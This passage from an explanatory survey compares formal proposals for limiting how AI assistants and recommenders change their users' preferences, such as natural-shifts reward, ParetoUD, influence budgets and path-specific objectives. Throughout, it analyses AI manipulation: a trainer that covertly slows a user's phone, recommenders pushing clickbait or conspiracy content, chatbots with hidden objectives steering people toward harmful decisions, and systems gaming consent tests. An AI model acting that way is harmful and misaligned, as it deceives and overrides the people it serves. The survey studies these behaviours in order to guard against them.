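Carroll and colleagues also doubt that one can separate a person's weights from their present preferences. When Bob rates conspiracy theories at −100, his rating may already account for how much he cares about the happy believer he would become. Giving that believer a separate weight would then count him twice.

Pettigrew's rule is meant for people making their own decisions, who can set the weights as they see fit. An assistant could ask Alice to set hers when she first requests help with her diet. She might give later requests no weight for three months and full weight after that, or let a doctor's advice override her choice of weights. This would make her wishes clearer and limit how long they bind her. But the Alice who wants fast food might set the weights differently, and using the earlier Alice's weights gives that earlier self the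 final say.

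## Limiting influence by comparison with an absent assistant

Choosing among Alice's selves is hard partly because the assistant may have helped produce some of them. A designer could instead ask what Alice would have come to want without the assistant. This requires a forecast of how θ would have evolved under π_noop, the policy of always doing nothing, but no theory of which preferences are good. Designers have proposed using this forecast to score the assistant's actions, limit how far θ may move, and set a minimum that every version of the person must receive.

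### Scoring by the preferences the person would have had

The natural-shifts objective replaces the person's actual θ with the one they would have had under inaction:

maximize E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

At each step, the formula averages the reward functions, weighting each by the probability that an undisturbed person would have had the corresponding θ.

Suppose the office worker has θ = 0.2 for two rounds and would then move to 0.8 without the assistant's influence. A natural-shifts assistant makes staples for two rounds and paperclips afterward, whereas an assistant with the initial-reward objective would make staples forever. The natural-shifts assistant gains nothing by persuading the worker, because its score doesn't depend on the θ that persuasion produces. Under the same rule, if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant shows him conspiracy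 material once more and then stops, because he would return to θ_natural after one step if left alone.

However, a person left alone may want something that goes badly. Derek, the would-be poet, would stay ambitious if left alone, so the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him unhappy. A trusting news reader would go on trusting a recommender that showed only news. Under the rule, the recommender therefore values every piece of clickbait at 8, as the trusting reader would, and shows it at every step, although the actual reader, disillusioned by the clickbait, values it at 1. Carroll and colleagues add that an assistant following the rule gives up on helping people improve on their natural course.

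The formula also averages over everything that might have happened. Suppose the worker would have been equally likely to end up with θ = 0.2 or θ = 0.8. The average is 0.5, so the assistant makes the mixed batch, worth 50, even when it can see that this worker has θ = 0.2 and would value 90 staples at 72.

### Forbidding any departure from the baseline

Constrained real-time reward, which Carroll and colleagues propose, scores each step by the person's actual θ but allows only policies that leave the evolution of θ as it would have been:

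maximize E[ Σ_t R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

In the last example, this assistant makes the 90 staples. It cannot persuade the worker of anything, so it no longer matters that some values of θ are easier to satisfy than others.

The constraint rules out much ordinary help. In the Overcooked kitchen, a person who started at θ = 0 and made soup alone would come to like delivering onions. If the robot carries the onions instead, θ stays at 0, so the most obvious way to share the work counts as forbidden influence. In most of the paper's examples, inaction is the only optimal policy under this constraint.

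The constraint also misses some influence, because it compares probabilities rather than outcomes for individual people. If chance would have settled the worker's θ at 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, the assistant could flip a coin and persuade the worker to adopt whichever value came up. The probabilities would be unchanged, so by definition the assistant would have had no influence, even though it had decided what the worker wanted. Ruling this out would require comparing each person's θ with the value that same person would have had without the assistant, which nobody can observe.

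### Ignoring gains that pass through preferences

A less restrictive aim is to let the assistant change preferences by accident but never reward it for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the state into a robust part, S, and a "delicate" part, Z. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. People's political beliefs might be an example. The machine then scores an action a by

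U(a, π, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward, π is the policy the machine expects to follow afterward, and Z_ā is the course that the delicate part would have taken under a default action, ā. In a diagram of causes and effects, this removes every path that runs from the action through Z to the reward.

In their illustration, a machine is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the machine can push them into the river. An ordinary reward maximizer pushes them. If the person's position is delicate, the machine evaluates the short path as though the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the machine takes the short path. It therefore adapts to the change without having had an incentive to cause it. An assistant that treated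 θ as delicate would likewise have no incentive to persuade the office worker.

Carroll and colleagues group this approach with natural-shifts reward, but the two differ in timing. Farquhar and colleagues restart the forecast from the current state at every decision. After one piece of clickbait, their recommender would detect the reader's disillusionment and switch to news. Judged by the reader's preferences at each moment, this scores 26 over ten steps, compared with 17 under natural-shifts reward and 50 for showing only news. The path-specific recommender still shows the first piece of clickbait because removing the paths through preferences hides losses as well as gains.

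Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not under random fumbling.

Their own experiment shows what happens without stability. They used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a platform may fairly win return visits through good service. They tried three stand-ins for the undisturbed interests: the interests users would develop under random recommendations, the interests produced by a rule that slightly strengthens each user's favorite at every step, and the interests users had at the start. All three slowed the change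 in interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed these users' interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows the same topics more often, whether or not it gains from the change.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also describe a user who happens to be most interested in content that would radicalize them. Carroll and colleagues think many real settings are unstable.

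Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure a path-specific effect, because the experiment would have to show how someone reacts to a recommendation while having the preferences they would have had without it. A simulation can calculate the effect, but the method then depends on a good model of how people change.

### Learning the baseline from past behavior

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues showed how a platform might build such a model from records it already keeps. Their neural network reads the lists of items a user has seen and the choices they made, and outputs a probability for each preference u the user might now have. An assumed formula for how people choose turns this into a prediction:

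P(next choice | history, next list) = Σ_u P(next choice | u, next list) · P(u | history)

Training compares the network's predicted choices with the real ones, so it doesn't require direct observations of preferences. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had it pick a list, drew a choice from the network's prediction, added both to the history and repeated the process. Before exposing anyone to the new system, the platform can average many such runs to estimate how a user's preferences would likely change.

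The researchers then measured how far that course departs from "safe shifts", changes in preference that they were willing to trust:

distance = Σ_t E[ (value of the chosen item under the induced preferences) − (its value under the safe preferences) ]

The distance is large if a recommender makes people enjoy things they would otherwise have had little interest in. One safe reference was the user's initial preferences. The other was the preferences the user would develop under a recommender that picks at random, which approximates having no recommender. The ideal reference would have been the preferences of someone who could take in all the available content and choose freely, but no such person exists to supply data.

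Finally, they trained a penalized recommender to maximize the sum of three values: what its items were worth under the user's current preferences, under their initial preferences and under the random-recommender preferences.

All the users were simulated. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy, and they chose more predictably in some regions of preference than in others, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The table compares a myopic recommender, a long-horizon one trained by reinforcement learning (RL), and the penalized version of the latter, when training and scoring both used the true rules of the simulation:

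| Whose preferences value the items | Myopic | RL | Penalized RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.71 | **7.49** | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | **6.21** |
| The user's under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | **4.57** |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | **16.05** |

The RL policy's total was 35% below the myopic policy's, which was 40% below the penalized policy's. These percentages are less impressive because the penalized policy trained on the same sum that the researchers used to rank the policies. The separate rows are more informative. The RL recommender produced the most engagement, but the items its users chose had negative value under their initial preferences. Avoiding this reduced engagement by about 30%.

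A real platform would not know the true rules, so the researchers repeated the training inside their learned model. Under the true rules, the penalized policy scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36, while the model estimated 15.15 and 7.17. The model ranked the policies correctly but gave the harmful one more than twice its true score. A platform that audited its recommender with such a model could choose the better policy and still greatly underestimate the worse one's damage.

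The researchers built the simulation so that an RL recommender would act on its incentive, and they expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways. They also had to assume a formula for how people choose, although predictions held up reasonably well when the formula was somewhat wrong. The random recommender was not neutral, because simulated users drifted under it in the direction opposite to where the myopic and RL recommenders pushed them.

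### A budget for influence

Instead of penalizing influence, a designer could cap it. Kanwal and Tran compare the assistant's policy π with a baseline policy π₀ and set two limits:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step t

Here d measures distance, B limits the total and δ_max limits each step. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to control how fast preferences change. They leave all three open because a designer's choice of them will reflect judgments about what matters as well as facts about people.

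The office worker example shows some problems with the formulas. Suppose θ would have stayed at 0.5, the budget B is 1 and δ_max is 0.1. The assistant can move θ to 0.6 in the first round, because Δ(t) measures the gap from the baseline at time t, not how quickly the gap grew. A speed limit would apply to the difference between Δ(t) and Δ(t − 1). Holding θ at 0.6 also uses 0.1 of the budget every round, so the budget is gone after ten rounds, and in a longer game the assistant would have to move the worker back. Likewise, a pupil who came to enjoy mathematics would use up the tutor's budget just by continuing to enjoy it.

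The distance is also between averages. If an assistant turned half its users into people who care only about staples and the other half into people who care only about paperclips, the average would stay at 0.5 and the measured influence would be zero. Comparing whole distributions would detect this change.

### Help that every self accepts

A cap treats good and bad changes alike. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that allows any amount of influence as long as no version of the person would be worse off by their own standards. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

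EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of π when θ scores every step. Inaction always passes, since it ties with itself. Their ParetoUD objective therefore asks for a policy that passes and is also Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one. ParetoUD recommends inaction only when every alternative either makes things worse by some θ or improves them by none.

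The rule never compares one self's numbers with another's, so it doesn't need a common scale for Bob before and after his conversion. Carroll and colleagues describe it as a generalization of Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires that people judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

The rule permits help in their example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The assistant can talk Taylor into either career or do nothing. These numbers fit their description:

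| Taylor's reward parameter | Stays stuck | Becomes a cook | Becomes a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ_stuck | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| θ_cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| θ_teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because no action is best in all three rows. In every row, both careers are better than staying stuck, but neither career is better than the other in all three. ParetoUD therefore allows either career, which leaves the choice of Taylor's career to the assistant.

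In Bob's case, only inaction passes the test. Under θ_natural, each step of showing conspiracy theories is worth −100, while a step of doing nothing is worth 10, so a policy that shows them k times scores 110k less than inaction. Diana's case has the same reward values, so when she is tired, the test rules out every nudge from her AI trainer.

Unanimity can be a weak safeguard. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but his anxiety lowers his rating of each day from −1 to −5. ParetoUD allows this because both the calm and the anxious Charlie would rather drink two units than one, and the rule never compares one Charlie's ratings with the other's.

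Unanimity can also block good help because it gives a veto to every self the assistant could produce, including those it never would. Suppose a more persuasive assistant could convince Taylor that indecision is a kind of freedom. If that Taylor preferred to stay stuck, neither career would pass the unanimity test. An assistant with more power to change people may therefore have fewer ways to help them.

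The table shows what the paper finds optimal under each rule, with real-time reward for comparison. For the news reader, the paper treats showing news as inaction.

| Person at the start | Real-time reward | Natural-shifts reward | Constrained real-time reward | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob with θ_natural | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Ambitious Derek | Leaves him alone | Encourages him throughout | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
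| Trusting news reader | Shows news, then clickbait at the last step | Shows clickbait throughout | Shows news | Shows news |
| Tired Diana | Nudges her | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |
| Charlie | Leaves him alone | Frightens him into aiming for three | Leaves him alone | Frightens him into aiming for three |

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and it does so in four of these five cases. Carroll and colleagues agree that it is very conservative. However, they designed most of these cases around a conflict between selves, so the count is weak evidence of how often everyday requests would fail the test. They also suggest that a developer should reconsider whether to build the system if only inaction passes.

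### What counts as doing nothing

All of these rules depend on the baseline, and changing it can reverse what they require or forbid. Suppose the news reader's platform already shows clickbait by default, so inaction means more clickbait. Constrained real-time reward then requires the recommender to disillusion the reader at the same time as inaction would have. ParetoUD forbids switching to news, because the trusting reader values clickbait at 8 and news at 5. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that treating news as inaction was somewhat arbitrary.

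A baseline can also be so bad that almost anything improves on it. If nobody in the office makes the large batches when the assistant is inactive, inaction is worth 0. An assistant that made 90 paperclips in each of three rounds would earn 135 by θ = 0.5 and 270 by θ = 1, so it would pass the test of unambiguous desirability, even though the worker with θ = 0.5 wanted mixed batches, worth 150. It would fail if the baseline were a simple assistant that always makes mixed batches. Requiring only that a service be better than nothing protects people less when they depend on it more.

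For social media, Carroll and colleagues list several baselines that researchers have used: a reverse chronological feed, another recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all. Researchers can sometimes measure the last of these. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being, but also followed the news less. Such an experiment measures the effect of leaving a platform, which may differ from the effect of never having joined.

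For an AI tutor, doing nothing could mean the pupil has no lessons, reads a textbook or learns from a human teacher. If the baseline is no lessons, constrained real-time reward would forbid the tutor from making a reluctant pupil enjoy mathematics. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education. The AI tutor could then change the pupil about as much as a good teacher would, and leaving the pupil as bored as before would count as a departure from the baseline.

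A therapy chatbot raises a harder problem, because a client may get worse without treatment. An assistant required to match what would happen in its absence would have to let the client decline. ParetoUD would permit treatment if every version of the client preferred it, but a client whose depression made them want to be left alone could block the treatment.

Once a service is in use, "doing nothing" could mean stopping now or never having started. Stopping may itself change people. In Kirk and colleagues' study, users became sadder over the month about their chatbot conversations ending. A baseline that restarts from the person's current state also leaves out any influence the assistant has already had. If the baseline restarts each morning and the limit on moving θ is 0.02 a day, the assistant can move the office worker's θ from 0.5 to 1 in 25 days without breaking the limit.

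Comparing with a world in which the service never existed prevents this, but predictions about that world become less accurate over time. After ten years, the person who never had the assistant might have a different job and different friends, and it is unclear why that imagined person's preferences should govern the real one. Carroll and colleagues still find the comparison useful for theory, and advise particular caution about influence wherever inaction is hard to define.

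### When the natural course is a bad one

Even a perfect prediction of how a person's rewards would change without the assistant would not show that those changes were worth preserving. Keswani and colleagues collected answers about kidney allocation that drifted with no assistant involved, perhaps because participants thought more clearly or perhaps because they grew tired. An inaction baseline treats both kinds of change the same way, because both would have happened without the assistant.

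The comparison also removes only one assistant, leaving every other influence in place, including advertisers and rival assistants. If a competitor's recommender would have turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, constrained real-time reward forbids his own assistant from preventing it, and natural-shifts reward scores the assistant by what the converted Bob would want. Limiting each assistant separately doesn't limit their combined influence either, since ten services that each move θ by 0.05 could together move it from 0.5 to 1.

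Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but inadequate when someone is already heading toward addiction, discrimination or violence. If a person is slowly becoming addicted to gambling, for example, natural-shifts reward increasingly scores the assistant by what a gambler wants. Constrained real-time reward rules out any help that would change the outcome, and ParetoUD allows help only if the person would still accept it once addicted.

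## Judging influence by how the change comes about

How far a preference has moved doesn't show whether a good argument or a trick moved it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. If an assistant used invented stories to strengthen Bob's belief in a conspiracy theory by the same amount, it would use up the same influence budget.

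In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that an AI system can go wrong either by causing illegitimate changes in people's values or by preventing legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on the process behind a change, much as people can call an election legitimate without liking the winner. Ammann suggests judging it by how far the person directs the change and could slow, stop or redirect it. Keswani and colleagues want AI to make a similar distinction for moral judgments, following changes that come from reflection and ignoring those that come from fatigue.

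A limit on how far or how fast θ may move treats open and covert influence alike if θ follows the same course under both. Diana, the tired woman with an AI personal trainer, could be influenced in either way. In the open version, the trainer reminds her each evening that she has said she wants to be fitter, tells her truthfully how people tend to feel after a walk, and offers to stop. She goes out reluctantly, and after a month she enjoys exercise. In the covert version, the trainer secretly slows her phone's connection every evening until scrolling bores her and she goes for walks instead. After a month she enjoys exercise just as much.

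Ammann's standard favors the open version, because Diana cannot redirect a process she doesn't know about. But suppose she knows she will be tempted to switch the trainer off, so she asks for one that she can't switch off for a month. She then directs the change by giving up the ability to stop it, and the two parts of the standard conflict.

### What a person wants to want

Diana may want to keep scrolling and also wish she didn't want to. This wish is a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. George (2001), in *Preference Pollution*, argues that markets ignore such wishes and so shape people's tastes poorly. A company can make money from Diana's desire to scroll even if she wishes she didn't have it.

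In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that any ethics of preference change needs meta-preferences. Even the idealized preferences discussed earlier depend on them, because wanting to be guided by what you would want with full information and no pressure is itself a meta-preference. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) conclude that recommenders should learn what users want to want. They reject a ban on changing preferences because users often consent to the change.

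If Diana wishes she enjoyed exercise, both the open and the covert versions give her what she wishes for. To tell them apart, the trainer would also have to know how she wants to change, since she might want to come to enjoy exercise but not through a trick.

Meta-preferences can also conflict, and people can have preferences about their meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues give the example of wanting one's preferences to be consistent. Meta-preferences are open to influence too, like the higher-level parameter φ considered earlier. For example, the trainer could first make Diana admire athletes and then help her become one.

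### Asking before and asking afterwards

A person can consent to influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who asks a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. They suggest that a social media platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and, after a change, whether they approve of it. They add that platforms have conflicts of interest, and that it may be wrong to respect some meta-preferences.

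If Diana signed up for evening reminders, she consented to the open version. She consented to the covert one only if she agreed to undisclosed methods, much as volunteers in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo. Such broad consent may be sincere, but it doesn't let her refuse a particular method she would hate. The Diana who signs up may also be more energetic than the one who gets the reminders, so the question of which Alice the assistant should obey comes up again.

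Asking for approval afterwards has a deeper problem, which one of Kanwal and Tran's proposed conditions illustrates. They require that a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by their final θ, stay below some tolerance. They don't specify how to measure dissatisfaction, but one option is the gap between the best total the person could have had and the total they got, both scored by the final θ. With Diana's earlier reward values, and counting either method as a nudge, ten evenings give:

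| What the trainer does | Diana at the end | Her total | Best possible total | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges her every evening | Energized | 1,000 | 1,000 | **0** |
| Never nudges her | Tired | 100 | 100 | **0** |
| Nudges her for three evenings, then stops | Tired | −230 | 100 | **330** |

Diana fully approves whether the trainer changes her or leaves her alone, so the test gives no basis for choosing between the two. Bob's reward values are the same as Diana's, so converting him to conspiracy theories also passes. The test is circular because the influence produces the person who judges it. Influence fails the test only when the change doesn't last, so an assistant that has started to influence someone has a reason to complete the change.

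One remedy is to ask for Diana's approval only after telling her what the trainer did. She might be glad that she exercises and still be angry about the phone. This separates her view of the result from her view of the method, but it works only if the trainer hasn't also changed her view of such methods.

### What makes influence manipulative

Another approach is to forbid manipulation, which requires defining it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that existing definitions draw on four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

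A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. If the trainer earns a reward for each workout, it has this incentive in both versions. But the incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model may imitate manipulative characters in novels without any reward for influencing people, and a system with the incentive may never learn to act on it.

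A system has intent, in their sense, if it makes sense to describe it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness. One possible test is to change the effect of an action and see whether the system adapts. If the trainer stops slowing the phone once this no longer leads to walks, it was slowing the phone to get Diana to walk, whereas a faulty connection would stay slow. Intent therefore distinguishes the covert version from an accident, but not from the open version, since an honest trainer would also drop reminders that didn't work.

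The two versions do differ in covertness, which is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. When a person knows about the influence, Carroll, Chan and colleagues call it persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. But people can be partly aware. Diana may know that the trainer wants her to walk without knowing that its developer chose the wording by testing thousands of versions on tired people. Asking her whether the trainer changed her behavior is unreliable, because such questions can incline people to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) concludes that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but that relying on it can backfire. For example, a test for covertness would miss a trainer that openly announced a campaign of guilt and flattery.

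Harm is usually defined by comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. Diana is healthier, so the slowed phone doesn't harm her unless losing control over her own choices counts as a harm. Organ donation forms raise the same question, because changing the default greatly increases registrations, partly through inertia. Neither case may count as manipulation if manipulation has to be harmful, but if harmless influence can also be manipulative, a ban on manipulation will rule out some influence that leaves people better off.

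Manipulation doesn't require lying. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can mention real crashes that happened recently.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person toward an objective that is hidden from them. By this definition, slowing the phone is manipulation if the trainer's real objective is to get Diana to renew her subscription, but not if the only objective is the fitness she asked for. The paper cites an experiment in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the chatbots were not told which tactics to use.

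### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of its role instead of satisfying a person's preferences as fully as possible. A good assistant, in their view, doesn't presume to know what the person wants. It helps the person make an informed decision when a choice is hard, without pretending to know which option is better. It recognizes that the person's values can take priority over a momentary request, and it lets those values change through exploration, reflection, choice or drift. It doesn't manipulate or restrict the person, and it may refuse to help them harm others.

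The right behavior depends on the role. People hire personal trainers to push them, so Diana's trainer may repeat a reminder after she groans. A general assistant that did the same might overstep, and neither should secretly slow her phone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train language models in roughly this way. The people who rate replies usually judge whether the replies are helpful, harmless and truthful, not whether they personally want them. But a rater who reads one conversation would not see the slowed phone or the change in Diana over a month. The proposal also doesn't replace the other tests, because an assistant that has to avoid manipulation still needs a definition of manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide what the ideal of a good assistant requires.

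### Kanwal and Tran's five conditions

Kanwal and Tran go furthest in turning these ideas into formulas. They allow a system to pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only if it meets five conditions, which they call "meta-preferences". But a designer would set these conditions, and they may differ from what Diana herself wants to want.

| Condition | Formula | What a designer still has to choose |
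|---|---|---|
| **Inner coherence:** a person's wants, goals, identity and values should not conflict too much | Σ_t γᵗ · D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh | The measure of conflict, D_coh, and the tolerance, ε_coh |
| **Reflective endorsement:** the person should approve in the end | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl | The measure of dissatisfaction, D_refl, and the tolerance, ε_refl |
| **Bounded influence:** preferences should not move too far or too fast | The limits described earlier | The distance measure, the limits and the baseline |
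| **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that shape preferences should not grow | E[error(b_{t+1})] ≤ error(b_t), for each relevant belief b | Which beliefs are relevant and how to measure error |
| **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less the system knows about what a person wants, the more it should preserve their options | None | The measure of options and how much weight to give it |

In these formulas, s_t is the person's situation and beliefs at time t, τ is the whole course of events, and θ_T is the final preference state.

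The coherence condition can require influence. Suppose Diana would exercise on 10% of evenings if she followed her short-term wants and on 90% if she followed her goals. By one measure that Kanwal and Tran suggest, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this conflict is 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten such evenings add up to 5.3 without discounting, so if the tolerance is 2, the trainer is not allowed to leave her as she is. It can remove the conflict by getting her to enjoy exercise, openly or covertly, or by talking her out of wanting to be fit. Kanwal and Tran note that people may sometimes need to revise a goal to fit their deeper commitments, so a designer needs some further basis for deciding whether to change her wants or her goals.

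Checking for epistemic integrity can reveal some manipulation that a ban on lying would miss, because the check concerns what a person believes rather than what the system tells them. Suppose Diana's risk of a heart attack in the next ten years is 2% and she thinks it is 3%. If the trainer tells her true but frightening stories until she thinks it is 30%, her estimate is much less accurate even though the trainer never lied.

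The slowed phone is a less clear case. Diana's beliefs about exercise stay accurate, but she now wrongly thinks she lost interest in her phone without any outside cause. Secretly slowing the phone fails the condition only if the designer counts beliefs about why one's wants have changed.

The empowerment condition distinguishes the two versions more clearly, although it is the only one without a formula. Researchers often define empowerment as how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next. Slowing the phone reduces Diana's control over it, while an open reminder leaves her options unchanged. But the condition matters less as the trainer becomes more certain about what she wants.

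Kanwal and Tran describe the five conditions as one possible set. Their formulas show where a designer has to make a judgment, but the designer can't yet use them to determine whether a particular trainer is acceptable.

### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

Diana's reluctance to exercise may have come about in a questionable way. Perhaps the streets near her home are unsafe, and she has stopped wanting to go out. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explained such adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Elster objected to the process, in which people unconsciously adjust their wants to relieve frustration. His objection does not apply to someone who deliberately cultivates a taste for what is available, even if they end up with the same preference.

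Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who apply this idea to social conditions. People who live under oppression may come to want only what it allows them. An assistant that serves these preferences may help people live with the oppression without helping them escape it.

Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that people can reasonably act on those they would endorse on reflection. For example, a runner who can no longer run after an injury may come to love swimming without self-deception. Zinke also argues, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, that it can seem morally right to satisfy a preference by changing it instead of changing the world. If the runner still longs to run, helping them lose that desire may be the kindest option.

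Reasons to act on an adaptive preference don't justify causing it. The Overcooked robot blocks the plates until the person comes to like delivering onions. The person may endorse this new preference on reflection and have good reason to act on it, but the robot still removed the alternative to produce it. The same is true of the slowed phone. Designers therefore need one rule for responding to preferences people already have and another for removing options in ways that will change those preferences.

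### Could an assistant learn or check the criterion?

Even if designers agreed on a criterion, an assistant would have to learn how it applies to a particular person. A standard DR-MDP has no place for Diana's view of how she is changed, but the extension that Carroll and colleagues suggest, in which people also rate changes in θ, could include it. One way to write this is to score each step by

R_θ(s, a, s′) + C_θ(θ′, a)

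where C_θ(θ′, a) is how someone with θ rates coming to have θ′ through action a. Suppose tired Diana rates becoming energized at 150 if the trainer reminds her openly, and at −50 if it slows her phone. An open reminder is then worth −100 + 150 = 50 to her, compared with 10 for being left alone, and slowing the phone is worth −150. Her own ratings now favor the open version and rule out the covert one, although energized Diana may disagree.

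An assistant can't easily learn C from behavior, because people rarely choose between different ways of being changed. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, model a case in which choices do help. Options have attributes, and when an attribute becomes salient, a person decides whether it should count in future choices. For instance, an employer might decide to ignore race. The paper identifies when an observer can tell from people's choices that such decisions follow a meta-preference.

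Similarly, if Diana starts taking the stairs and cooking healthier meals as well as going for walks, she may have decided that her health should count for more. By contrast, a slow phone would mainly change her evenings. However, the trainer can also affect which attributes she finds salient.

The trainer could ask Diana about her meta-preferences, but she can't report a method that was hidden from her. Somebody else would have to inspect what the trainer did. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that outside researchers rarely get access to commercial recommenders, and that companies have little reason to publish evidence of their own manipulation. Manipulation could also be disclosed to users directly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* explores an interface that does this, and measures shifts in belief to test whether the disclosure counteracts the manipulation's effects.

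A system rewarded for passing a test also has a reason to game it. If Diana's consent raises the score, the trainer can learn when she is most likely to say yes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a design that could remove some of this incentive. The assistant would rank two courses of events only if the user's instructions were the same at every moment in both. It would then gain nothing by persuading the user to give instructions that are easier to carry out.

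If the same idea applied to θ, the trainer would help Diana whatever her θ was, without trying to change it. It would then have no reason to slow the phone, but also no reason to help her come to enjoy exercise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

### When one person's consent is not enough

Diana can consent only for herself. If AI trainers get most of her colleagues to walk at lunchtime, a colleague who can't walk may feel pressured to join in or may be left out, even if they don't use an assistant.

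Tomašev and colleagues model these wider effects. Each person has values V, and each person's assistant keeps an estimate, M, of those values. At every step, M moves a fraction λ of the way toward V. Apart from small random changes, V moves by

α · (M − V) + w_soc · (neighbors' average − V) + w_learn · (E − V)

Here α is the assistant's influence, w_soc is the influence of the person's neighbors, and w_learn is how quickly people learn from experience. E is the values that would work best in current social conditions, which drift and sometimes change suddenly.

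The middle term spreads one person's change to others. If each person has four neighbors and w_soc is 0.2, an assistant that moves one user's values by 1 also moves each neighbor's by 0.05 at the next step, even though the neighbors have not consented.

The model also shows how assistants could hold back a whole society. Suppose E moves at a steady speed v and everyone in a group has the same values. The update rules then imply that people settle at a fixed distance behind E:

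distance = (v / w_learn) · (1 + α/λ)

If v is 0.01 and w_learn is 0.1, people without assistants (α = 0) stay 0.1 behind. With α at 0.2, the distance rises to 0.5 if the assistants update slowly (λ = 0.05), but only to 0.14 if they update quickly (λ = 0.5). A slow assistant keeps pulling its user back toward their old values. In the model, people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values, so they may keep relying on it while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They conclude that assistants should adapt as values change to avoid the risk of locking in old ones.

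This conclusion depends on what E represents. The model rewards people for having values that suit current conditions, so adapting quickly is an advantage by assumption. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical claims, and that resisting a social change can be a moral necessity. If E moved toward oppressive norms, slow assistants would help people keep their earlier values, while fast ones would encourage the adaptive preferences that worried Elster.

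Carroll and colleagues suggest that the DR-MDP could also represent social change if θ stood for a group's combined preferences. A designer would then need rules for weighing different people's preferences against each other and earlier preferences against later ones.
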